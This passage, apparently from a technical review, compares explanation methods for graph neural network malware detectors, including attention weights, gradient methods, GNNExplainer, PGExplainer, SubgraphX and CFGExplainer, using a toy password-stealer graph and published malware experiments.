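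Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that they could train models with quite different attention weights and nearly the same predictions, and that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. In their view, whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether the explanation must be faithful or only plausible. The question stayed open partly because, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, both sides relied mainly on experiments.

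The objection about mixing is weaker against GATT, because all mixing between nodes in a GAT passes through attention weights, and GATT follows those weights from layer to layer. In Jain and Wallace's models, the mixing happened in a part of the network without attention weights. The objection that weights ignore content still applies fully. One remedy from the text debate is to multiply each weight by its gradient. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that this ranked words better than the weights alone. It would also make the explanation specific to a class, since the gradient depends on which output is chosen.

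The test with equal weights matters for graphs too, because nearly equal weights don't show which parts of a graph are important. *i-WiViG* (2025) compares methods on graphs made from images. One of them, GSAT, learned edge weights that were almost all close to 0.5, and its explanations scored around zero for faithfulness on all three datasets. The paper's own method, which trains for sparse weights, produced weights with a much wider spread and scored much better. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), attention was the most faithful of three explanations when training penalized spreading it across many edges. Without the penalty, GNNExplainer was more faithful. So developers may be able to make a detector's attention easier to interpret, but they have to do it during training.

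### Attention in the readout

Attention can also weight nodes instead of edges. In attention pooling, the model gives each node a score and either uses the scores as weights in the readout or keeps only the highest-scoring nodes. Lee, Lee and Kang (*Self-Attention Graph Pooling*, 2019) compute the scores with a graph layer, so a node's score reflects its surroundings as well as its own features. This looks attractive for malware because the model itself would produce a short list of blocks for the analyst.

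Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether attention scores are highest for the right nodes, using tasks where those nodes are known, such as counting the green nodes in a coloured graph. Under typical conditions, attention made little difference or did harm. One model that kept only its top-scoring nodes counted correctly in 99.6% of graphs of the size it had trained on, but in 17% of larger graphs. Across all the test graphs, its attention scores separated green nodes from the others with an AUC of only 0.75.

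The outcome depended heavily on the random initialization, and models that began with poor attention never recovered. In a test on images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, one model classified 93% of the clean images correctly, but its attention had an average AUC of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across training runs. A detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its attention marks the right blocks.

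An older technique did better. Knyazev and colleagues took a model without attention, removed one node at a time and recorded how much the output changed. On the colour task, this found the green nodes with an AUC of 0.99. They then used these measurements as training targets for attention, which raised its AUC on the digits from 0.78 to 0.97. But an analyst who needs to explain a single verdict could use the measurements directly, without attention.

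The meaning of a node's score also depends on where the model pools. If the model discards nodes at the input, the selection shows which blocks the later layers could use. Knyazev and colleagues warn that after several rounds of message passing, a node's score reflects its whole neighbourhood, just as its vector does. A high score on one block may therefore be due to code several jumps away.

Shin and colleagues tested their graph-level extension only with a sum readout. Their principle is to follow whatever calculation the model performs, and from this one can work out what other readouts would require:

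- **Mean.** Divide every score by the number of nodes. The ranking stays the same.
- **Attention pooling.** Multiply each target node's scores by that node's pooling weight before adding them up.
- **Max pooling.** For each number in the graph's vector, the largest value among the nodes wins and the others drop out. An explanation would have to record the winner for each number and follow only the paths that lead to it. It would also need to know how much each number matters to the classifier, which attention weights can't tell it.
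- **Hierarchical pooling.** The graph shrinks between layers. If the model drops nodes, the paths through them end there. If it merges nodes into clusters, the share of each node in each cluster becomes another factor in the product, and someone has to divide the scores of edges between clusters among the original jumps.

The last two are considerably harder than the sum, and Shin and colleagues report no experiments on either.

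### Two malware detectors that put weights on models

Two recent malware detectors use learned weights in their explanations, but the weights apply to models or parts of models, not to pieces of the program. Both detectors come from the group that wrote the 2025 survey of malware detection, and both classify control flow graphs of Windows programs from the same collections (512 malicious and 319 harmless programs).

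*Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) trains three different GNNs, one of them a GAT. Each gives a probability that the program is malicious. Another network scores each GNN's output and converts the three scores into weights with a softmax. It then multiplies each output by its weight and passes the results to a final classifier.

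The authors interpret these weights as each GNN's contribution to the decision, which is only roughly right. The weights depend only on the three probabilities, so two different programs with the same probabilities get the same weights. The final classifier can also amplify an input with a small weight or ignore one with a large weight. A weight of 0.6 on the GAT means at most that the GAT's probability was weighted more heavily than the other two before the final step, and it doesn't identify any block.

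To explain the decision in terms of the code, the method runs a separate gradient-based explainer on each GNN. It rescales each GNN's edge scores to sum to 1, then averages them using the three weights. If an edge has rescaled scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 and the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, its final score is 0.006 + 0.002 + 0.025 = 0.033. All the information about the program comes from the gradient explainer. The method doesn't use the GAT's own edge weights, although GATT would apply to the GAT because it uses a mean readout.

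The combined detector reached 86.1% accuracy, against 83.7% for the GAT alone. Judging by the published figures, it classified 143 of the 166 programs correctly and the GAT classified 139. Both caught 93 of the 102 malicious programs, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Averaging the three GNNs gave 82.9%. These results don't show that the attention weights helped, because the combined detector also has a trained final classifier, which averaging lacks. A fair version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test would keep that classifier and make the three weights equal.

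Shokouhinejad and colleagues plot fidelity curves for the explanations but give no numbers. They report that the combined explanation does better than those of the single GNNs on the retention test and about equally well on the removal test. But they test each explanation on a different model. If the combined detector's predictions change less often when parts of the graph are removed, its retention score improves even if the explanation is no better.

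The second detector is a mixture of experts, a model in which a small network called a router weights the outputs of several specialised parts. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) uses six experts that share the same node vectors but summarise them differently. Each expert takes the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum, and either treats all nodes equally or favours those with many connections. In the main version, the router picks two experts for each program and gives them weights that add up to 1.

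Here the weights have a more exact meaning, because the model's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. But an expert's contribution is its weight times its output, so an expert with a weight of 0.7 and a nearly neutral output can matter less than one with a weight of 0.3 and a highly confident output. It also doesn't help an analyst much to learn that the decision relied on the standard deviation over well-connected blocks.

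The equal-weights test is available for this detector, since the authors trained a version in which all six experts count the same:

| How the experts are weighted | Accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Router picks two, with a penalty for uneven use | 93.59% | 146 |
| All six equally | 92.31% | 144 |
| Router picks two, no penalty | 91.67% | 143 |
| Router picks one | 91.03% | 142 |
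| Router weights all six | 89.10% | 139 |

The counts follow from the published percentages. On a single split into training and test data, equal weights beat three of the four learned versions and lose to the best by two programs. The version in which the router weights all six experts ties with the best earlier detector in the comparison. There is little sign that this detector needs its learned weights, so by Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard there is little reason to treat them as an explanation. The weights also partly reflect a rule that the designers imposed, the penalty for uneven use of the experts. Without this penalty, the router chose the same pair of experts for most programs, and adding it spread the choices out.

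The edge scores again come from running a gradient explainer on each chosen expert and combining the results using the router's weights. The router also takes the program as input, so an edge may affect the verdict by changing which experts are chosen. The formula misses this effect because it holds the choice of experts fixed.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues report that the version with two experts and the penalty has the best explanations by both fidelity measures. They again show the results only in plots and compare different models. Neither paper runs the direct check, which would be to take one trained detector, combine its experts' edge scores once with the router's weights and once with equal weights, and compare the two explanations on the retention and removal tests.

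## How mask, gradient and search methods explain a whole graph

Explainers that don't rely on attention fall into three families. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the verdict is to each edge or feature. Mask methods look for a small set of edges that preserves the verdict, and search methods test candidate subgraphs. The best-known mask and search methods for GNNs are GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which date from 2019 to 2021. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) still uses GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, alongside gradient methods.

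An invented program shows how the methods differ. It steals saved passwords by one of two routes, depending on which browser it finds:

```
          +--> R1 --> E1 --> S1 --+
start ----+                       +--> end
          +--> R2 --> E2 --> S2 --+
```

R1 and R2 read the passwords, E1 and E2 encode them, and S1 and S2 send them out. Suppose a classifier with two rounds of message passing responds to a read block, an encode block and a send block in a row. Give every edge a weight of 1, which an explainer can lower towards 0. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the weights of R1→E1 and E1→S1, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ those of R2→E2 and E2→S2, the probability that the program is malicious is

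$$P = \min(1,\; a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2)$$

The readout adds up the two routes and the classifier caps the result at 1. For the whole program the sum is 2, so $P$ is 1. Deleting any one edge leaves a sum of at least 1, so $P$ doesn't change. Occlusion scores each edge by deleting it and measuring the drop in $P$, so it gives all eight edges a score of zero. The example adapts one from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which shows that single deletions and gradients both fail when either of two inputs is enough for the full output.

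### Gradient methods

Saliency is the simplest gradient method. It takes the derivative of the verdict's probability with respect to each edge weight, at the weights the graph actually has:

$$\text{saliency}(u \to w) = \left|\frac{\partial f(G)_y}{\partial \omega_{uw}}\right|$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give a score for each edge and each node feature, such as a block's count of arithmetic instructions.

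Saliency fails on the password stealer, giving every edge a score of zero. The sum is so far above the cap that a slight change to any edge has no effect on the output, a problem called saturation. Even without saturation, saliency shows what would change the verdict, which may not be what produced it. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) tested saliency on a simulated infection, where the right explanation for a newly infected node is the neighbour that infected it. Saliency put much of the weight on the node itself, because the node would have ended up sicker if it had started sicker.

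Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* partly to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline that stands for the absence of information, moves to the real input in a straight line, and adds up the gradients along the way. For input $x$, baseline $x'$ and feature $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

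All edge weights start at a baseline of 0 and rise together to 1. When every weight is $t$, the sum over the two routes is $2t^2$, which reaches the cap at about $t = 0.71$. The gradient for R1→E1 is $t$ up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the integral is 0.25. The other three edges on the routes also get 0.25, and the four edges at the start and end get 0.

The scores add up to 1, the difference between the probabilities for the full program and the baseline. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check it. They also tried the method on a graph-level task, predicting whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other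 pairs for −3%.

Completeness holds only relative to the baseline, and program graphs have no obvious baseline. If the baseline is the same program without its jumps, and the classifier gives it a 0.6 probability of being malicious, the edge scores of a program rated 0.9 add up to only 0.3. The straight line from the baseline to the program also passes through graphs in which every jump exists at, say, 40% strength, and the classifier was never trained on such graphs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the class of methods and the path are fixed in advance in such proofs, so the method still depends on assumptions.

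### GNNExplainer: fitting a mask to one graph

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that tells as much as possible about the model's prediction $Y$. Ying and colleagues express this as mutual information:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is already trained, so $H(Y)$ is fixed, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the model's prediction.

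Taken literally, this has an odd consequence. Suppose a program has a 0.9 probability of being malicious. A subgraph that the model considers harmless with a probability of 0.99 would beat one that keeps the original 0.9, because its entropy is 0.08 bits and not 0.47. In practice, GNNExplainer uses a cross-entropy loss, which names the label $y$ to be explained. With the usual penalties, it minimises

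$$-\log P(Y = y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)) \;+\; \alpha \sum \sigma(M) \;+\; \beta\, H(\sigma(M))$$

Here $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge, and $\sigma$ converts each number into a weight between 0 and 1. The operation $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight. The second term penalises large explanations, and the third penalises weights far from both 0 and 1.

The explainer starts with random weights and repeatedly runs the model on the weighted graph and adjusts $M$ by gradient descent, for a fixed number of steps. A cut-off then turns the weights into a subgraph. Using the weighted graph as an "average" graph, instead of averaging over many subgraphs, is mathematically justified only if the model is convex. GNNs aren't convex, but Ying and colleagues found that the results were often good anyway. GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. It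 hides a feature by substituting values drawn from the data, because zero can be informative, for example when it means that a block makes no calls.

On the password stealer with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no entropy penalty, the loss is 0.8 for the whole graph, 0.4 for both routes alone, and 0.2 for a single route. Giving all four route edges a weight of 0.71 also keeps $P$ at 1, at a loss of 0.28. GNNExplainer therefore ends with one route if it runs for long enough, and the random starting weights determine which one. A strong entropy penalty pushes every weight above one half towards 1, so it may keep both routes instead.

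The solution with weights of 0.71 is an example of what Yuan and colleagues call "introduced evidence" in their survey. A jump is either in a program or not, so a mask with fractional weights may preserve the verdict in a way that no real subgraph can.

Harmless verdicts pose a different problem, because when one class is the default, there may be no pattern to find for it. If a model calls every program harmless unless it detects a malicious route, an empty graph also gets the harmless verdict, so the size penalty favors removing the whole graph. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists this problem with default classes among the known pitfalls of testing explainers.

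### PGExplainer: one network for many graphs

GNNExplainer has to start again for every program. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train one small network to predict the masks for a whole collection of graphs. For a graph-level verdict, PGExplainer takes the final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN computed for the two ends of an edge, and outputs a score:

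$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i;\, z_j])$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network. PGExplainer is more likely to keep an edge with a higher score. During training, it draws random masks according to these scores, runs the GNN on the masked graphs, and measures how far the predictions are from the original ones. It then adjusts the MLP to reduce the total error over all training graphs, plus penalties like GNNExplainer's.

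Once trained, the explainer needs only one pass over a new program's edges to explain it. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. They also scored graph-level explanations against known patterns, which Ying and colleagues had not done, and reported an AUC up to 24.7% higher than the best alternative's. For the mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, the patterns were two chemical groups. Luo and colleagues left out the non-mutagenic molecules because they contain no known pattern. The same problem arises when explaining why a program was judged harmless.

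The two routes in the password stealer are symmetric, so R1 and R2 have identical vectors, as do E1 and E2, and S1 and S2. PGExplainer must therefore give R1→E1 and R2→E2 the same score. If most malicious programs in its training set have just one such route, it learns to keep those edges and marks both routes here. It avoids GNNExplainer's arbitrary choice because it learned from programs in which the route was indispensable. A network trained on unrepresentative programs would also apply their patterns to new programs.

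### SubgraphX: searching for a connected piece

The first two methods score edges and then assemble a subgraph. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) search for whole subgraphs instead, and only connected ones, because they find disconnected pieces hard to understand.

SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search. The whole graph is the root of the tree, and each branch removes one node. If a removal splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece. It continues down a branch until the subgraph is small enough, then starts again from the root, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best small subgraph it has found.

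It scores a candidate by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The candidate is one player, and each node outside it is also a player. If the players join in a random order, with the features of absent nodes set to zero, the candidate's Shapley value is the average amount by which the probability rises when it joins.

If route 1 is the candidate, the probability rises from 0 to 1 when it joins, unless R2, E2 and S2 have all joined before it. Among these four players, route 1 comes last in a quarter of all orders, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Route 2 has the same value. With a limit of three blocks, the two routes tie for first place, and SubgraphX returns one of them.

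With a limit of five blocks, the highest-scoring group is Route 1 together with the start block and R2. It scores 1 because no complete route is possible until this group joins. The analyst would see one full route and a fragment of the other.

The exact calculation is far too slow for most graphs, so SubgraphX averages over 100 random groups of other players. It also counts only the nodes within $L$ steps of the candidate as players, where $L$ is the number of message-passing rounds, and leaves everything further away blank. Yuan and colleagues tested these shortcuts on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms:

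| Method | Seconds per molecule | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX, exact Shapley values for nearby nodes | over 36,000 | not available |
| SubgraphX, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, sampling from nearby nodes | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX scores much better than the other methods on the removal test, but its Shapley values are higher for subgraphs whose absence lowers the probability, which is close to what the test measures. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer instead optimise for preserving the prediction when only the explanation is kept. PGExplainer's advantage over GNNExplainer on known patterns also doesn't appear in these scores.

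Ignoring distant nodes did no harm on these molecules, but it does on the password stealer. E2 is three steps from the nearest block of route 1, and the classifier has only two rounds of message passing, so E2 always stays blank and route 2 is never complete. Route 1 then scores 1, as if route 2 did not exist. The shortcut relies on the limited range of message passing, but the readout and the classifier combine parts of the program at any distance. In a program with thousands of blocks, most duplicated code would be out of range.

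Computing time is another obstacle for large programs. With the published settings, each step down the tree tests up to 12 removals, and each test takes 200 runs of the model. Cutting a program from 4,000 blocks to 400, one block at a time, would take about 8.6 million runs for the first descent alone. Removals that split the graph would reduce this number, but probably not enough to make the search practical.

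### Where the methods disagree

The results for the password stealer are as follows, with GNNExplainer using only the size penalty and PGExplainer trained mostly on programs with one route:

| Method | Each edge of route 1 | Each edge of route 2 | Other edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer, one run | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
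| GNNExplainer, another run | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| PGExplainer | high | same as route 1 | low |
| SubgraphX, at most three blocks | selected, or route 2 instead | selected, or route 1 instead | not selected |

Only the scores of 0 are plainly misleading. A single route, such as one of two identical decoding loops, is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary, so it scores 0 on both the retention test and the removal test. Marking both routes raises the removal score to 1. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) argues that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary, and only the pair of routes meets that standard. One route is enough to confirm that the file is malicious, but someone who wants to disable the theft has to know about both.

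### What changes with a whole graph

Most of the formulas stay the same when the verdict concerns a graph and not a node. The differences are in what the explainer has to consider:

| Method | Verdict on one node | Verdict on a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Zero for every edge out of the node's reach | Any edge can have a score |
| GNNExplainer | Mask covers the node's neighbourhood | Mask covers all edges |
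| PGExplainer | Input also includes the target node's vector, $z_v$ | Input is the edge's two ends only |
| SubgraphX | Search starts from the neighbourhood and never blanks the target | Search starts from the whole graph and can blank any node |

A graph-level decision has no target node on which to centre the explanation, so all $2^M$ subgraphs of a graph with $M$ edges are candidate explanations. Even the password stealer's graph, with only 8 edges, has 256 candidates.

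The explanation can also be disconnected, as the two routes are without the start and end blocks. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can return both routes as separate pieces, but SubgraphX can include both only by adding a harmless block to join them. Luo and colleagues offer an optional penalty that encourages neighbouring edges to be kept or dropped together. On this program, it would favour adding harmless edges at the ends of the routes.

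None of the three original papers tests its method on a verdict about a chosen part of a larger graph. The natural extension is to restrict the mask or the search to nodes whose messages can reach that part. PGExplainer would also need some indication of which part the verdict concerns, perhaps an extra input vector, because otherwise it would give an edge the same score for every alert.

### How masks and gradients are related

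Ying and colleagues presented GNNExplainer as an alternative to gradient methods, which they considered unsuitable for graphs, partly because of saturation. But GNNExplainer adjusts its mask by gradient descent, so gradients still determine the result. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and two co-authors, 2025) works out the connection between the two approaches.

Ignoring the penalties, the best mask value for an edge is 1 if raising its weight anywhere between 0 and 1 always increases the model's output for the label being explained, and 0 if raising it always lowers that output. In these cases, GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. For a GNN with a single linear layer, the ideal explanation consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively, and integrated gradients and occlusion give identical scores.

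He and Mishne tested this on a graph of 2,000 nodes in which the model classifies a node by whether it has more red or blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a crude rule that keeps every edge with a positive gradient. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means the two masks are proportional. For a "red" verdict, GNNExplainer gave blue neighbours a weight of zero, the same as irrelevant grey ones. Running it again for the label "blue" recovered the blue neighbours. An analyst could likewise rerun it on a malware verdict with the label "harmless" to find the code that supports that label.

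The theory has less support for graph-level verdicts. He and Mishne varied edge weights between 0 and 1 in networks trained on real data. Only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the condition rarely held there. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the simple rule, and He and Mishne suggest that the penalties may be the reason. The graph-level data were molecules, proteins and sentences, so it is unknown whether the resemblance extends to large program graphs.

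A second result concerns the layers of the network. If an edge has a separate weight in each layer, its contribution in layer $m$ to the output $z$ is

$$C^{(m)}(u \to w) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_w^{(m)}} \cdot \frac{\partial x_w^{(m)}}{\partial x_u^{(m-1)}} \cdot x_u^{(m-1)}$$

where $x_u^{(m-1)}$ is the vector of node $u$ before that layer. In a linear GNN this gradient score is exactly the drop in output from deleting the edge in that layer. The formula resembles GATT, since its first factor covers all paths from the edge to the output. But it also takes account of what the message contains and which output is being explained, both of which GATT leaves out.

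The proofs mostly concern linear GNNs with two classes and treat edges one at a time, which He and Mishne acknowledge can miss dependencies between edges. The password stealer is such a case. At full weight no edge has a positive gradient, so the simple rule selects nothing, while GNNExplainer finds a route. Still, saliency has been a strong baseline in comparisons of explainers, often beating more elaborate methods. A mask method that takes hundreds of model runs should at least outperform the signs of the gradients, which can be computed in a single run.

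### Explaining one verdict or describing a class

All these methods explain why the model gave this program its label. A class-level explanation instead describes the pattern the model uses to identify malicious programs in general, which for the toy classifier would be "read, encode, send". That helps in judging whether the model has learned something sensible, but it doesn't show that this program contains the pattern twice, or where.

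Luo and colleagues say that PGExplainer gives a global view of the model because one network learns from many graphs, but its output is still a set of edges in one graph. Ying and colleagues suggested combining the explanations for a class by aligning them with a typical example and taking the median. Alignment is difficult when the explanations vary in shape, as they would across malware families.

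XGNN (2020) generates a new graph that the model assigns to the class with high probability. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues warn that the generated pattern may not occur in any real graph. A class can have several patterns, and GNNInterpreter (2022) looks for them by generating graphs from different random starting points. It evaluates each graph by the model's class score. A high score shows that the model assigns the generated graph to the malware class, but not that it classifies real malware based on the same pattern.

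*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes GraphOracle, which collects subgraphs from real graphs by random walks and trains a classifier on how similar each input graph is to each subgraph. The weights of the last layer then rank the subgraphs for each class. On MUTAG, the top-ranked subgraph for mutagenic molecules was a nitro group, a known cause of mutations.

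They also tested two earlier models, ProtGNN and PGIB, that learn typical patterns for each class. They subtracted the retention score from the removal score, so higher is better. With half of the patterns selected, ProtGNN scored 0.5 percentage points and PGIB −21.9. A negative result means the model did worse with only the supposedly important patterns than without them. The test hides similarity scores inside the model and leaves the molecule intact. It therefore shows whether the classifier uses a pattern, but not whether removing those atoms would change the prediction. GraphOracle also has to be trained as the classifier, so it can't explain a malware detector already in use.

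## Experiments on malware: does the highlighted part keep the verdict?

Most experiments with explainers on malware use a version of the retention test. The researchers keep the top-ranked 10% or 20% of a program's graph, run the classifier on that part alone, and count how often it gives the right label. Strictly, they should count how often it repeats its verdict on the whole graph, but that verdict rarely differs from the right label when the classifier is accurate.

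### CFGExplainer

Herath and colleagues designed CFGExplainer for classifiers that sort malware into families, such as Zbot or Vundo. To their knowledge, it was the first explainer built for malware classification with GNNs. Their classifier has three message-passing layers, which compute a vector of 128 numbers for each basic block, and a final layer that assigns the program to one of twelve classes.

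CFGExplainer leaves this classifier unchanged and trains two small networks on the block vectors. A scorer reads each vector and gives the block a score between 0 and 1. CFGExplainer multiplies the vector by that score, so a block with a score of 0.1 keeps only a tenth of its vector. A surrogate classifier then tries to predict, from the weighted vectors, which class the GNN chose. For $m$ programs, the training minimises

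$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log Y_i[C_i]$$

where $C_i$ is the GNN's class for program $i$ and $Y_i$ holds the surrogate's probabilities. The error adjusts both networks together, so the scorer learns to favour blocks that help the surrogate. Nobody has to mark the important blocks by hand.

The scores therefore show which blocks the surrogate relied on, and the GNN may have used different ones. Herath and colleagues trained a new classifier because training the GNN further would have changed the vectors they wanted to explain. They could have avoided the problem by freezing the GNN's own final layer and using that instead. The formula also has no penalty for high scores, unlike GNNExplainer's, so a scorer that gave every block a 1 might do nearly as well in training.

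In the second stage, pruning, CFGExplainer removes the lowest-scoring blocks in steps. For a program with 1,000 blocks and a step size of 10%, it removes 100 blocks, runs the GNN again on the rest, rescores them, and removes another 100. Blocks removed later rank higher. Rescoring is necessary because removing a block changes its neighbours' vectors. In the published algorithm, removing a block erases its jumps but leaves its twelve counts in place. A GNN layer that includes each node's own vector would still use those counts, so the test would measure the loss of connections more than the loss of code.

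### A large lead over three general explainers

The data were 1,056 control flow graphs, divided equally among eleven malware families and one class of harmless programs. The labels came from a majority vote of five antivirus scanners. The largest graph had 7,352 blocks and 13,576 edges. The classifier was right 98% of the time when given whole programs, compared with about 8% for guessing.

| Explainer | Accuracy with top 10% of blocks | Accuracy with top 20% | Average over all sizes | Minutes per explanation |
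|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFGExplainer | 52% | 71% | 80% | 3.9 |
| PGExplainer | 19% | 34% | 51% | 6.4 |
| SubgraphX | 16% | 20% | 48% | 127.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 11% | 17% | 49% | 42.8 |

With only the top 20% of blocks kept, CFGExplainer has the highest accuracy in all twelve classes, though that accuracy ranges from 96% for the Swizzor family to 45% for Sdbot. Its lead over PGExplainer is probably larger than the table suggests, because PGExplainer's published figures for the twelve classes average 29%, not 34%. Still, CFGExplainer's top 20% of blocks were not enough to identify the right family for more than a quarter of the programs.

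Herath and colleagues attribute CFGExplainer's lead partly to its ability to pick up patterns that a malware family shares, which GNNExplainer and SubgraphX cannot do. PGExplainer can also pick up these patterns, but it scores edges, and they think blocks matter more in a control flow graph.

The choice of test probably helped too. SubgraphX is better suited to the removal test, and Herath and colleagues ran only a retention test. GNNExplainer's 11% is close to guessing. Its rankings may be almost useless on these programs, or the classifier may handle most small fragments badly, however they are chosen. A result for randomly chosen blocks would have helped to separate these two explanations, but Herath and colleagues don't report one.

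CFGExplainer is faster per program, but it first needs 2 hours and 11 minutes of training. With training included, its total time is lower than GNNExplainer's from the fourth program onwards. The comparison with PGExplainer is less clear. Herath and colleagues point out that PGExplainer's input can cover every pair of blocks, which is 54 million pairs for the largest program. But Luo and colleagues' formula requires only the edges that exist, at most 13,576 here, so an implementation limited to those edges might be much faster.

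### Reading the highlighted code

Herath and colleagues then read the top 20% of blocks in 11 to 15 programs from each malware family. They found three recurring signs of disguise. Some blocks overwrote the result of a function call immediately after the call, some used the XOR operation in ways that suggested encryption, and some contained instructions that do nothing.

For the password-stealing Ldpinch family, they could reconstruct a whole behaviour, in which the program starts a second process with two threads. One thread reads data from a pipe (a channel between processes) and sends it over the network, and the other writes incoming data back into a pipe.

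The Ldpinch example shows that the selected blocks can contain code an analyst would want to see. It is weaker evidence about the classifier, because the reconstruction depends on function names such as `CreateThread` and `send`, which the classifier's counts leave out.

Some of the smaller findings are also doubtful signs of malware. One example of an overwritten result follows a call to the Windows function `Sleep`, which returns no result. Herath and colleagues themselves note that do-nothing instructions occur in harmless programs and that programmers often use XOR to set a register to zero.

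The reading also has no comparison group. They don't report reading the other 80% of the blocks, or a random 20%, so XOR instructions and suspicious calls may be just as common in those blocks. In a program with 7,352 blocks, the top 20% is 1,470 blocks, and almost any selection of that size from a piece of malware would include something suspicious.

Saqib, Fung and colleagues built GAGE, an explainer that uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate subgraphs. It keeps those whose class probabilities are closest to the whole program's, so it optimises directly for retention. When they read the selected code, they found XOR loops and obscure jumps, much as Herath and colleagues had. They had no reference explanations for malware, so they also tested GAGE on the molecules in MUTAG. In a mutagenic molecule, it marked chlorine and hydrogen atoms. Chlorine isn't part of either chemical group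 that Luo and colleagues used as the reference, so this result gives GAGE little support.

Saqib and colleagues also report that GAGE was more accurate than CFGExplainer on seven classes of program (87% against 83%). These figures compare whole systems that use different graphs and describe the blocks differently, so they don't show that GAGE chooses better explanations for the same classifier.

### Why gradient methods came first elsewhere

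Warmsley and colleagues found that gradient methods did better than perturbation methods on malware. This doesn't contradict the CFGExplainer results, because Herath and colleagues included no gradient method. They mention saturation as a weakness of gradients, but didn't test whether it mattered for their classifier.

The tasks also differed, as Warmsley and colleagues studied detection, where the model only has to tell malicious programs from harmless ones, while CFGExplainer studied classification into malware families. A fragment can keep the label "malicious" if it contains any suspicious code, but to keep the label "Zbot" it has to contain something that separates Zbot from ten other families. An explainer that learns what the members of each family have in common should have a greater advantage in family classification. Warmsley and colleagues measured fidelity and sparsity, while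 CFGExplainer measured accuracy at fixed sizes and left fidelity to future work.

*On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, a later study, supports Warmsley and colleagues. It compares five explainers on one detector with 94.7% accuracy. Three gradient methods did best: integrated gradients, saliency, and guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that passes only non-negative gradients back through the network. PGExplainer came next and GNNExplainer last. CFGExplainer wasn't in the comparison. PGExplainer also beat GNNExplainer in Herath and colleagues' table, and these are the only two methods that both studies tested.

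### Shrinking the graph before explaining it

Researchers often shrink large program graphs before giving them to the model. In *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques*, Mohammadian, Higgins and colleagues (2024) tested four reduction methods on 2,833 Windows programs. The one they prefer, Leaf Prune, deletes every node with at most one edge in a single pass.

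Many of these nodes are isolated. The function call graphs contained 139 million functions in 126 million separate components, so at least 113 million functions had no recorded calls. Removing them greatly reduces the work, and detection accuracy, averaged over two kinds of graph, rose slightly from 94.5% to 95.4%.

Leaf Prune can remove nodes that an explanation needs, because an important node may have only one edge. In the four-block program from the start of this report, block A has one edge (to B) and so does block D (from B). Leaf Prune would delete both and keep only the decoding loop. Block D makes the network call, so the detector's input would not include the call, and even a faithful explanation of the verdict could not show it.

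Mohammadian and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to the reduced and unreduced graphs and kept the top-ranked edges. On function call graphs, accuracy was at least 92% even for the smallest selections. On control flow graphs, accuracy was lower, starting at 75% when they had first reduced the graphs with Walk Index Sparsification, which removes edges between poorly connected nodes.

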